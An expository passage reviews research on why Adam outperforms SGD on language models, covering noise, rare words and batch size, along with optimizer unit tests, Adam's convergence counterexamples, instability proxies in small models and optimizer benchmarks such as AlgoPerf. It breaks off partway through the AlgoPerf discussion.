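Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proposed that heavy-tailed noise is one cause of SGD's poor results on language models. Adam did much better than SGD on BERT, where the noise was heavy-tailed. On ImageNet, where the noise was not heavy-tailed, SGD reached 75.4% validation accuracy and Adam reached 71.6%.

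Norm clipping made SGD faster on BERT but left it far behind Adam, which suggests that outliers are not the whole problem. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately worked better. On a smaller language model, SGD with this kind of clipping roughly matched Adam, and a version with adaptive thresholds beat Adam on a 12-layer BERT, with a validation loss of 1.615 against 1.718. But clipping by value also reduces differences in scale between parameters. With a threshold of 1, for example, it turns the gradient (500, 1) into (1, 1). Its success therefore does not show that outliers were the problem.

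In 2023 Kunstner and colleagues removed gradient noise by training on full batches, and Adam still did better than SGD. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) reported in *Is your batch size the problem?* that Adam's advantage grew as the noise disappeared. Noise is therefore not necessary for the gap, although it could still contribute to it in ordinary training.

### Rare words

The next explanation concerned word frequency. In text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, those outside the top 1,000 are each rare but together make up about 38% of the text. An optimizer that learns rare words slowly therefore has a high average loss.

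Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the loss

½(π₁w₁² + π₂w₂² + …),

where πₖ is the frequency of word k. The frequencies act as curvatures, so a rare word is a flat direction in a badly conditioned valley. If two words have frequencies 0.1 and 0.0001, gradient descent with η = 10 fits the common word in one step but takes 693 steps to halve the error on the rare one. Sign descent is unaffected by the frequencies because they don't change the sign of the gradient.

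In a small GPT-2 model, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on all frequency groups. To test whether the imbalance in word frequencies causes this difference, the researchers created a similar imbalance in an image task. To the ten MNIST classes, which have about 5,000 images each, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, marked with small barcodes. Gradient descent and Adam both reached zero loss on the original dataset. On the new one, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. These runs used full batches, so sampling noise could not be the reason.

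Imbalance also slowed gradient descent on a linear model, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD. But imbalance does not always cause a gap between gradient descent and Adam. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent fits even the rare classes quickly. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

### SGD can match Adam with small batches

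Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions under which SGD works on language models. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens with SGD and with Adam, tuning the learning rate and momentum of each. SGD matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences but did much worse with batches of 1,024.

Small batches are noisier, so this result is hard to reconcile with heavy-tailed noise as the main cause. Clipping showed the same pattern, as SGD did equally well with or without clipping at the small batch size but diverged without it at the large one.

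Rare tokens alone do not explain the result either. At the large batch size, SGD did worse than Adam in every frequency group, especially on rare tokens. At the small batch size, SGD's extra disadvantage on rare tokens disappeared, although these tokens were just as rare.

The number of steps partly explains the gap between Adam and SGD. For the same amount of data, training takes about 40,000 steps with batches of 64 but only 2,500 with batches of 1,024. When Srećković and colleagues trained for more steps at a fixed batch size, the gap shrank.

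A larger batch also makes each step of sign descent more effective. If the true gradient is g and a single example's noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average sign of a batch gradient is

erf(√(B/2) · g/σ),

where the error function erf rises from 0 toward 1. For g/σ = 0.01, this is 0.064 at B = 64 and 0.25 at B = 1,024, so sign descent moves about four times as far downhill per step. SGD's average step is ηg at either batch size. To benefit from larger batches, SGD has to raise its learning rate, and the steepest curvature limits how far it can.

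SGD also finished ahead of Adam in two larger runs, one with 410 million parameters and a batch size of 8, and the other with 1 billion parameters and a batch size of 16. But Adam's β₂ was fixed at 0.95 throughout, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) found that on a 50-million-parameter model with a batch size of 16, Adam did about as well as SGD when β₂ was raised to 0.999. With a batch size of 1, Adam needed a β₂ of 0.9999 to match SGD.

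### No single cause across language, vision, genomics and graphs

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested the competing explanations on four kinds of data, using transformers and other networks. They clipped gradients for both optimizers, tuned the learning rate and momentum in each setting, and compared the final training losses.

Their genomics experiment removed the imbalance between words. They trained a 10-million-parameter GPT model on 2.7 billion letters of human DNA, with a vocabulary of four nucleotides and a marker for unknown positions. The nucleotides were about equally common, but SGD's loss was still about 11% worse than Adam's at a batch size of 256. SGD's loss was also about 20% worse on a molecular regression task, which had no classes.

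They found the opposite case in vision. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, they reproduced the large gap that Kunstner and colleagues had found with a vision transformer. After they modernized the network and added clipping, the gap shrank by 93%, although the classes were just as imbalanced.

SGD also trailed Adam without attention. Replacing attention with gated convolutions in a language model changed SGD's disadvantage from about 8% to 10%. Adam did not always win with transformers, either. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, a larger image dataset, SGD's loss was about 12% lower than Adam's at a batch size of 256.

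Smaller design choices could reverse the ranking. The table shows training losses after one pass through ImageNet-21K as ResNet-50 is changed step by step toward ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Each row keeps the changes above it, except the last, which is the original ConvNeXt. A positive lead means SGD did better.

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD's lead, as a share of Adam's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
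| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | 13.0% |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | 7.3% |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | −0.5% |
| Separate convolution for each channel | 6.071 | 6.791 | −11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | −15.5% |

The three changes together moved the result by 25 percentage points. Separately, they reduced SGD's lead by about 6, 3 and 2 points, which adds up to less than half the combined effect. An experiment that varies one feature at a time can therefore underestimate how much that feature matters.

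### The crossover batch size

For a fixed amount of data, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD toward Adam in all the main comparisons. The batch size at which the two optimizers performed equally well depended on both the data and the network, and was largest for image models. The advantage also switched with batch size in a 250-million-parameter language model and a 128-million-parameter vision transformer.

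In some settings, the same optimizer was ahead at every batch size tested. On the DNA data, Adam was ahead even at a batch size of one. With ResNet-50 trained for four passes through ImageNet-21K, SGD was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536.

To explain these differences, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues compared theoretical bounds for normalized SGD, standing in for clipped SGD, and sign descent, standing in for Adam. The comparison depends on a ratio r, which for a bowl whose axes align with the parameters is the sum of all the curvatures divided by the largest one. With d parameters, sign descent can have the better bound only if r is below about d^(1/3), which is 10 for d = 1,000. If all 1,000 curvatures are equal, r is 1,000 and normalized SGD has the better bound at every batch size. If the curvatures are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is about 7.5 and the bound for sign descent can become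 the better one as batches grow.

This model shows how a crossover can arise but does not yet predict where. The researchers assigned each network to a case based on which optimizer had performed better, without measuring r. The two bounds also measure the gradient differently. The sign descent bound limits the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is never smaller than the Euclidean norm used for SGD, so comparing the bounds directly favors SGD.

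### Inferring a cause from a remedy

Adam takes relatively long steps for parameters with small gradients. A gradient can be small because a word is rare, because the curvature is low or because later layers pass back little signal. Adam can help in each case, so its success does not show which cause made SGD slow.

Knowing which part of the network benefits from Adam narrows the possible explanations for its advantage but does not settle which is correct. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter language model with Adam on some layers and SGD on the rest, at a batch size of 1,024.

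| Layers trained with Adam | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Normalization | 11% |
| Embedding | 33% |
| Output | 69% |
| Output and normalization | 83% |
| All three | 88% |

The large effect of the output layer fits the rare-word explanation, because this layer has separate weights for each word. But the layer could also benefit from Adam for other reasons, such as its curvature. Adam still had an advantage in the DNA model, where the output layer distinguished only five symbols.

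At a batch size of 1,024, Srećković and colleagues found that Adam's direction with SGD's step length worked about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's step length behaved like SGD. This explains why norm clipping, which changes only the step length, could not close the gap between the two optimizers, but not why SGD's direction was poor.

A stronger test is to change the suspected cause while keeping the optimizers the same. Full-batch training showed that Adam's advantage does not require noise, and the barcode experiment showed that imbalance can create such an advantage. The modernized vision transformer showed that even these results hold only for the networks tested.

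Changing the batch size in such tests also changes either the number of steps or the amount of data processed. If SGD fails at a batch size of 1,024 but succeeds at 64 on the same amount of data, the successful run took 16 times as many steps. Repeating the small-batch run with the same number of steps as the large-batch run would show how much of the improvement came from the extra steps.

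## Unit tests for optimizers

Experiments on real networks rarely isolate a single difficulty, because changing one factor, such as the batch size, usually changes others too. Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver designed their 2013 unit tests to avoid this problem. The name comes from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small part of a program on its own.

### How a test is built

A test starts from one-dimensional pieces: straight slopes, parabolas, curves whose slope grows or shrinks exponentially, kinks and cliffs. The framework joins the pieces so that both the loss and its slope match at each junction. For example, a bowl, a slope and a plateau can be joined as follows:

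- ½x² for x up to 1,
- x − ½ for x between 1 and 3,
- 3.5 − e^(3−x) for x above 3.

At x = 3, the second and third pieces both have height 2.5 and slope 1. At x = 10, the slope is 0.0009, so SGD with learning rate η = 0.1 needs about 11,000 steps to cross the plateau. Crossing it in 100 steps would require a learning rate above 10, but SGD is stable in the bowl only at learning rates below 2.

A scale parameter stretches or shrinks the whole function. Stretching it horizontally by a factor of 100 makes the slopes 100 times gentler and the curvature 10,000 times smaller, so a learning rate that suited the original will be far too small.

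The test then adds one of four types of noise to the gradient.

| Noise | Effect on the gradient | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | adds a random number, which can flip the sign near a minimum | inputs that vary between examples |
| Multiplicative | multiplies by a random positive number | curvature that varies between examples |
| Cauchy | adds a random number that is occasionally huge | outliers in the data |
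| Masking | sets entries to zero at random | dropout and inactive ReLU units |

The same shape can be easy with one type of noise and hard with another. Multiplicative noise has no effect on sign descent, because it never changes the sign. If masking removes 90% of the gradients on a steady slope, SGD moves at a tenth of its normal speed, but Adam moves at about a third, because its second-moment estimate shrinks too.

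For tests with up to ten parameters, the framework combines one-dimensional functions, for example by adding them. Very different scales in two dimensions produce an ill-conditioned valley, and rotating the valley removes Adam's advantage.

### Curl and moving targets

Some tests have no loss surface. Temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, moves the estimated value of each state toward the estimated value of the next state. This target depends on the same parameters as the estimate, but the updates treat it as fixed, so they are generally not the gradient of any loss. They can circulate around the solution, a property called curl.

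The tests imitate curl by rotating every gradient by a fixed angle φ. On the round bowl ½(x² + y²), each step of gradient descent then multiplies the distance from the solution by

√(1 − 2η cos φ + η²).

With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9 without rotation, 0.954 at 60 degrees and 0.996 at 85 degrees. The run converges only if η is below 2 cos φ, which is 0.07 at 88 degrees. At 90 degrees it spirals outward at every learning rate. The curvature of the bowl is 1 throughout, so comparing it with the usual stability threshold of 2/η does not detect this failure.

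In other tests, the minimum moves during the run. If the minimum of a bowl with curvature 1 drifts by 0.01 per step, SGD eventually trails it by 0.01/η, where η is the learning rate. That distance is 0.1 at η = 0.1 and 1 at η = 0.01. If the learning rate decays toward zero, as many convergence theorems require, the distance grows without limit.

### Scoring a run

Schaul and colleagues ran about 350 optimizer settings on more than 3,000 tests, with ten seeds and 100 steps per run. That is about a billion updates, but each one involves at most ten parameters. Each score compares the drop in loss with that of SGD at its best fixed learning rate:

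(initial loss − final loss) / (initial loss − final loss of the best SGD).

Suppose the test is the bowl ½θ² with additive noise of standard deviation 1, and the run starts at θ = 10, where the loss is 50. The best learning rate for SGD is about 0.05, which reduces the expected loss to 0.015. Sign descent with η = 0.05 moves 5 units in 100 steps and ends near θ = 5, where the loss is 12.5. Its score is therefore (50 − 12.5)/(50 − 0.015) = 0.75. Other settings give the following results.

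| Setting | Final loss | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.05 | 0.015 | 1 | reference |
| Sign descent, η = 0.05 | 12.5 | 0.75 | passes |
| SGD, η = 0.001 | 40.9 | 0.18 | passes |
| Adam, η = 0.001 | 49.0 | 0.02 | insufficient progress |
| SGD, η = 2.1 | about 10¹⁰ | far below 0 | divergence |

Adam fails this easy test at its usual learning rate of 0.001 because 100 steps move it only 0.1. An optimizer that can handle a function's shape can therefore still fail if its settings don't suit the scale or the step limit.

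The results appear as color maps, with one cell for each pair of test and optimizer setting. Red and violet mark divergence, orange marks insufficient progress and yellow marks high variability. Green means acceptable and blue means excellent. If seven of the ten seeds score 0.9 and three score 0.05, the cell is yellow, because the median is good but more than a quarter of the runs made almost no progress.

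### What the experiment found

Well-tuned SGD was hard to beat, partly because the reference SGD is scored with a new learning rate for every test, while each of the other settings is scored across all the tests. Adaptive methods needed less tuning, so a single setting worked on a wider range of tests. This may matter more than the best possible score to someone who can do only one large run.

The experiment did not rank the optimizers. Its color map shows where a setting fails, but the proportion of red cells depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. The experiment also did not include Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced a year later.

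### Chaining tests

Starting each test with a fresh optimizer misses failures that depend on what the optimizer did before. Schaul and colleagues therefore proposed running tests one after another without resetting the optimizer's internal state, such as its running averages. An adversary would choose the order of the tests to try to make the optimizer fail.

A quiet stretch followed by a steep slope is such a sequence for Adam, which passes a test of each separately but overshoots when the slope follows the quiet stretch. Suppose the gradient has long been 1, then rises to 1,000 and stays there. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's first step on the slope has length 3.2η, and because m catches up much faster than v, the steps grow to 6.6η by the twelfth. If the slope leads to a minimum 100η away, Adam overshoots it after 17 steps. When a fresh test starts on the same slope, every step has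 length η, and Adam reaches the minimum after 100 steps.

The opposite order, a steep slope and then a plateau, makes Adam stall. An adversary would have to try both orders, but 3,000 tests can form 27 billion chains of length three, so the adversary would need a search method that extends the most harmful chains found so far.

### A convex problem on which Adam fails

Schaul and colleagues described passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for an optimizer to be considered general or robust. Adam is a good test of this claim because it became the standard method even though it fails on a very simple problem.

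*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) describes a problem with a single parameter x, restricted to the range from −1 to 1. The loss at each step is linear in x, and its slope cycles through C, −1, −1, where C is greater than 2. The average slope is positive, so the average loss is lowest at x = −1.

With C = 3, SGD moves x by −3η, η and η in each cycle, for a net change of −η, which is in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. After a few cycles, Adam's second-moment estimate repeats the following values.

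| Slope | v | √v | Movement of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76η |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97η |

The total is +0.68η, so x moves to 1, the worst point in the range. The large slope raises v just before Adam divides by it, which shrinks the one step in the right direction. v has mostly fallen back by the time Adam processes the small slopes. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks all three steps by the same factor.

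A β₂ of 0.1 is unusual, but Adam can also fail at ordinary settings. Reddi and colleagues ran it with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a slope of 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to x = 1. It also went there when the large slope came at random, with a probability of 1%.

"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" proves that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the optimum. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all met this condition, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

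Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, removed the condition by proving that, for any fixed β₁ and β₂, Adam fails on the three-step pattern with slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1 if δ is small enough. The result also holds for AdamW, NAdam, AdaMax and Muon. Adam fails even when the slopes come in random order.

However, this pattern does very little damage at ordinary settings. According to their formulas, with β₁ = 0.9 Adam moves the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.0027 at β₂ = 0.95, or below about 0.00005 at β₂ = 0.999. When it does, it ends at x = 1, the worst point, where the average loss exceeds the best possible one by 2δ/3. That is at most about 0.002 in the first case and 0.00004 in the second.

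### A repair that few people use

Reddi and colleagues also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example with C = 3, it divides all three slopes by 2.86, so the total movement is −0.35η, in the right direction. In their experiments, AMSGrad reached a lower loss than Adam on logistic regression and on a small image classifier.

AMSGrad never lowers its denominator, so a single outlier that slows Adam for several thousand steps would slow AMSGrad permanently. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple nonconvex example in which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

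### The best reply to the counterexample

The counterexample uses a problem that depends on β₁ and β₂, but in practice the problem is fixed and people can tune β₁ and β₂ until Adam works. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. The threshold rises with the number of batches in the dataset, so smaller batches require a larger β₂.

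For example, the table gives the movement for the pattern of 1,010 and −10 over a full cycle of 101 steps at β₁ = 0.9.

| β₂ | Movement of x per cycle | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.90η | wrong |
| 0.999 | 0.10η | wrong |
| 0.9999 | 0.08η | right |

At β₂ = 0.9999, v averages over about 10,000 steps and hardly changes within a cycle, so Adam divides all the slopes by nearly the same number.

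The guarantee depends on a threshold that nobody knows in advance for a real network. Adam reaches a point of zero gradient only if the noise vanishes there, as in a model that fits all of its training data. Otherwise it reaches a surrounding region whose size depends on the noise. Zhang and colleagues also prove that Adam can diverge when β₂ is too small, but Heilman and Mohanty point out that the proof's conditions do not cover every pair of β₁ and β₂.

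*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, the earlier version of the work, compared 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on a convex toy problem and on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adam did worst on all three when both values were small, so the toy problem correctly identified the bad settings. But it greatly exaggerated the harm, since the error at those settings was 70 times higher than at good settings on the toy problem and only 1.4 times higher on the image tasks.

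### Is passing necessary?

If a robust optimizer has to work on every problem with the same settings, it must pass the unit tests. The counterexample to Adam proves that Adam is not robust by this standard. But no fixed settings would let Adam meet it, so the standard doesn't help anyone decide whether to use Adam for a particular network.

An optimizer can fail these tests and still be useful. For about a decade, Adam trained most leading language models at settings where the counterexamples apply. The counterexamples require the gradients to cancel almost completely, with a rare large gradient barely outweighing many small ones. A network can have such gradients for some of its parameters and still train well if most of the possible improvement comes from the others.

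The failure is still useful because it implies that β₂ should rise as batches get smaller. This agrees with the language-model experiments by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, in which Adam needed a β₂ of 0.9999 to match SGD at a batch size of one. A failed test is therefore most informative when it comes with an explanation that researchers can check on a real network. Without that check, a toy problem can mislead. The quadratic, for example, gave the wrong boundary for Adam's loss spikes, while a steeper toy loss gave a nearly correct one.

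### The black-box suites

Benchmarks for black-box optimization inspired the unit tests. In these benchmarks, the optimizer can use the value of the loss but not its gradient. The best known, BBOB, dates from 2009 and is part of a software platform that Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) describe in *COCO*. BBOB has 24 functions without noise, and a companion suite has 30 with noise.

Some BBOB functions, such as the linear slope, stepped ellipsoid and sharp ridge listed in *LLaMEA* (2024), resemble the unit tests. Others, such as the Rastrigin function, have many local minima and test whether a method can search a whole region. The unit tests focus on local features because SGD and Adam do not search globally.

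BBOB shifts and rotates each function at random, so an optimizer can't benefit from a minimum that always lies at zero or a valley that always follows an axis. It also records how many evaluations the optimizer needs to reach each of a series of target losses, rather than the loss after a fixed number of steps. In the bowl example, final losses of 0.5 and 0.05 give nearly identical unit-test scores of 0.990 and 0.999. Counting the steps to each target would show the difference clearly.

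Hansen and colleagues recommend such a suite mainly for validating a finished optimizer. For design, they suggest using fewer functions, chosen to suit the question at hand. The unit tests work well for design because a failed test points to a specific difficulty.

Achtelik, Guzowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* that BBOB and similar suites cover only a small part of the possible loss surfaces. They use a language model to write new test functions that match a given list of statistical features, such as how well a quadratic fits the surface. Seven black-box methods ranked similarly on the generated functions and on the originals. A researcher could in principle measure these features on a real network's loss surface and generate matching tests, but the experiments used only functions of two or three parameters and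 did not include gradient methods such as Adam.

### Newer suites for gradient methods

The closest successor to the unit tests is the benchmark of HeavyBall, an open-source optimizer library. According to HeavyBall's *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the benchmark has more than 150 pass/fail tests, including one for escaping a saddle point. Each test allows 1,000 attempts to find good settings for each optimizer, and each attempt can last up to a million steps.

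| Optimizer | Success rate | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| PSGD Kron | 77.0% | 73 |
| AdamW, cautious version | 75.7% | 61 |
| AdamW | 72.3% | 108 |
| RMSProp | 55.6% | 114 |
| Muon | 51.0% | 129 |

PSGD Kron uses a preconditioner that accounts for interactions between parameters. The cautious version of AdamW skips any part of a step that the current gradient opposes.

With so many attempts, the success rate shows whether any setting of an optimizer can solve a problem. The number of attempts measures how much tuning the optimizer needs, which is closer to what Schaul and colleagues meant by robustness. The cautious version of AdamW passes only slightly more tests than the standard version but needs just over half as many attempts.

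Muon's result is further evidence against choosing an optimizer by its pass rate. Muon fails almost half of the tests, yet it is now more widely used than AdamW among the leading open language models. It was designed for large weight matrices, and on a single parameter it is only sign descent with momentum, so small test problems don't show most of its advantage.

In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) rebuilt the BBOB suite and its noisy version in JAX, a library that computes gradients automatically. Their collection has 3,024 problems with up to 1,024 parameters. They used it to train a controller that switches between optimizers during a run. On new problems, the controller beat each of those optimizers used alone, except when the budget was very small.

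The controller's performance, like that of an optimizer in a chained test, depends on what carries over at each change. A chained test changes the problem while keeping the same optimizer. The controller switches optimizers on a single problem, and it passes on only the best point so far and a typical step size because optimizers keep different kinds of internal state.

Van der Schelling and colleagues chose their training problems so that no single optimizer would dominate. This suits a method that learns to switch between optimizers, but average results on those problems don't show which optimizer is best in general.

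*PyTorch Optimizer*, a smaller project, compares optimizers on 15 functions of two parameters, but according to its documentation the results do not predict performance on neural networks. None of these newer projects describes chained tests with an adversary, although a test that makes Adam overshoot after a run of small gradients would be easy to add.

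## Small models, benchmarks and curvature measurements as early warnings

Artificial test problems run in seconds, but they poorly predict how optimizers rank on real networks. Before an expensive training run, researchers can also test their setup on small models, compare optimizers on a benchmark of real training tasks, or measure the curvature of the network they plan to train.

### Raising the learning rate in small models

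Some large transformers become unstable at settings that work well for smaller ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two such instabilities in small models by training them at unusually high learning rates.

Attention logit growth had first appeared in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. An attention layer computes a score, called an attention logit, for each pair of positions by multiplying a query vector with a key vector. A softmax then turns the logits into weights. Logits of 1.1 and 1 give weights of 52% and 48%. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold, the logits become 110 and 100, the larger one gets 99.995% of the weight, and the gradient passing back through the softmax shrinks by a factor of about 5,500. QK normalization keeps the logits small by normalizing the queries and keys.

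In output logit divergence, the scores for all the words drift to very negative values toward the end of training. It occurred in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. The z-loss prevented it, as it had in large models.

To summarize how well a model tolerates different learning rates, Wortsman and colleagues define learning-rate sensitivity as

S = average over η of [min(L(η), L₀) − L*],

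where L(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, L₀ the loss before training and L* the best loss in the sweep. They usually tried seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Suppose L₀ is 10.4, five runs end at 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5, and the two with the highest rates diverge. The excess losses are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 7.4 and 7.4, so S is 2.3. If a change to the model brings the last two runs down to 3.6 and 4.0, S falls to 0.39, although the best loss is the same.

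QK normalization allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Even with it, sensitivity to the learning rate increased with model size, and faster with depth than with width. A training recipe tested on a single small model therefore looks more forgiving than it will be at scale, so the trend across several sizes is more informative.

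### Predicting an instability before it occurs

Wortsman and colleagues also used small models to predict that a larger one would diverge. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 of 100,000, and every run in which it exceeded 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest logit as a function of model size. From the curve for a rate of 0.01 without QK normalization, they predicted that the largest logit would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion parameters. When they trained this model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

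This is good evidence because the prediction came before the run, but it is only one prediction about a known problem. The threshold of 10,000 came from runs that had already failed. To see whether they could have found the threshold without such failures, the researchers forced the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to different sizes. The loss began to worsen when the logits reached about 1,000. By 10,000, the loss was higher than that of a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone.

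The other prediction was based on gradient size, which fell toward Adam's default ε as models and learning rates grew. In a run with 4.8 billion parameters, a smaller ε improved the loss, which confirmed the problem.

Both predictions relied on a quantity that changes smoothly with model size. The experiments covered slow divergence but not sudden loss spikes, and the work contains no similar extrapolation for spikes.

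### How later work has used learning-rate sweeps

Later researchers have mostly used such sweeps to compare architectures. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) raised the learning rate until each variant of a language model diverged. The variant with QK normalization diverged at 0.06, and those with two other remedies diverged at 0.04. Normalizing the values as well as the queries and keys allowed a rate 1.5 times higher than normalizing only the queries and keys. The study also trained several of the most stable variants at an ordinary rate of 0.0003, and most beat the baseline.

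*SimpleGPT* (2026) tests stability by looking for the largest learning rate at which a model trains stably. A standard transformer already had trouble at 0.002, whereas one with QK normalization was stable at 0.02 and unstable at 0.2. These rates are ten times apart, so the test locates the limit only roughly. *LayerRoPE* (2026) uses the sensitivity formula and reports that its architectural change greatly reduced S at several model sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters.

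A wide range of workable learning rates doesn't guarantee a low loss. In *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves* (2026), QK normalization widened the range for GPT models but gave a higher validation loss. S also depends on how each optimizer converts the learning rate into a step length. If one optimizer's steps are ten times longer than another's at the same learning rate, sweeping both over the same rates isn't a fair comparison.

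Run length may matter too. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) found that 150-million-parameter models tolerated a wider range of learning rates when trained for 100,000 steps instead of 25,000. Wortsman and colleagues saw no meaningful change in learning-rate sensitivity between 50,000 and 200,000 steps. Both results could hold if only quite short runs exaggerate sensitivity.

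### What short runs miss

A short run can't show a failure that happens later. Semenov and colleagues ran the Sophia optimizer with settings taken from runs of 128,000 steps, and it diverged shortly after step 130,000. Even a test run half as long as the full run would have ended just before the failure. With smaller batches, Sophia also diverged in longer runs, and lowering the learning rate did not help.

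The best settings can also change with the length of training. Semenov and colleagues found that AdamW worked better with β₂ = 0.999 than with the popular 0.95 when they trained a 124-million-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens. A β₂ chosen in a short run may therefore be too low for a long one.

A complete short run compares optimizers more reliably than a long run stopped early. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. An optimizer that is ahead at the halfway point may finish behind, so they recommend comparing only final checkpoints.

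### Optimizer rankings change with size, batch and length

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speedup by how much training data each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and Muon needs 10 billion, Muon's speedup is 1.4. They tuned each optimizer separately because even similar ones need different settings. Lion, for instance, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

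Tuning mattered more than the choice of optimizer. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, while no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP, which both precondition whole matrices, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their speedup no longer came with better average scores on downstream tasks.

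The ranking also depended on the amount of data. The Chinchilla-optimal amount, a common guideline, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Muon did best at one to four times this amount, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix method, did better than Muon at eight times.

Semenov and colleagues instead ranked AdEMAMix and MARS (an AdamW variant designed to reduce gradient noise) ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Averaging out noise helps more when batches are small. But Semenov and colleagues also found that MARS, Lion and sign descent with momentum gained from larger batches, so larger batches do not favor a single family of optimizers.

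Small models predicted good settings for larger ones. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to the best settings for models with up to 520 million parameters, then extrapolated the curves to 1.2 billion. For AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the lowest found by a full search.

The prediction about which optimizer would perform best at scale is less reliable. A curve fitted to 16 runs implies that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, yet most leading open mixture-of-experts models use Muon. This is a reason not to reject an optimizer because of a trend in much smaller models, although the developers' choice of Muon is not a controlled comparison.

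### AlgoPerf: time to a target

Language-model comparisons can't show whether an optimizer works on other kinds of networks. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests optimizers on tasks that include image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. Each task fixes the data, the network, a validation target and a time limit. On ImageNet, for example, a ResNet-50 had to reach an error rate of 22.6% within 17.5 hours on eight V100 GPUs. An optimizer's result on each task is the time it takes to reach the target, or infinity if it misses the target.

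To combine results across tasks, AlgoPerf calculates the share of tasks on which an optimizer took at most τ times as long as the fastest optimizer on that task. The score is the average of this share over all τ from 1 to an upper limit, which rewards reliability more than occasional speed. With a limit of 4, an optimizer that is fastest on half of the tasks and fails on the rest scores 0.5. One that reaches every target but always takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest scores (4 − 1.5)/3, or 0.83.

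There are two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, each entry comes with a range or list of settings. The organizers try five settings per task and keep the fastest, then repeat this with five random seeds and take the median. Under self-tuning, the entry must work on every task without anyone adjusting it, but gets more time.

The first competition also included versions of the tasks with changes such as a different activation function or normalization layer. The organizers chose these versions after the entries were final. An entry that failed on an altered version lost its score on the original task.

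### Which methods failed in the first competition

In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 4,000 runs from this competition. Distributed Shampoo, which preconditions whole weight matrices, won under external tuning and was on average 28% faster than the baseline, NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum). But it was fastest on only two of eight tasks, and no entry reached every target.

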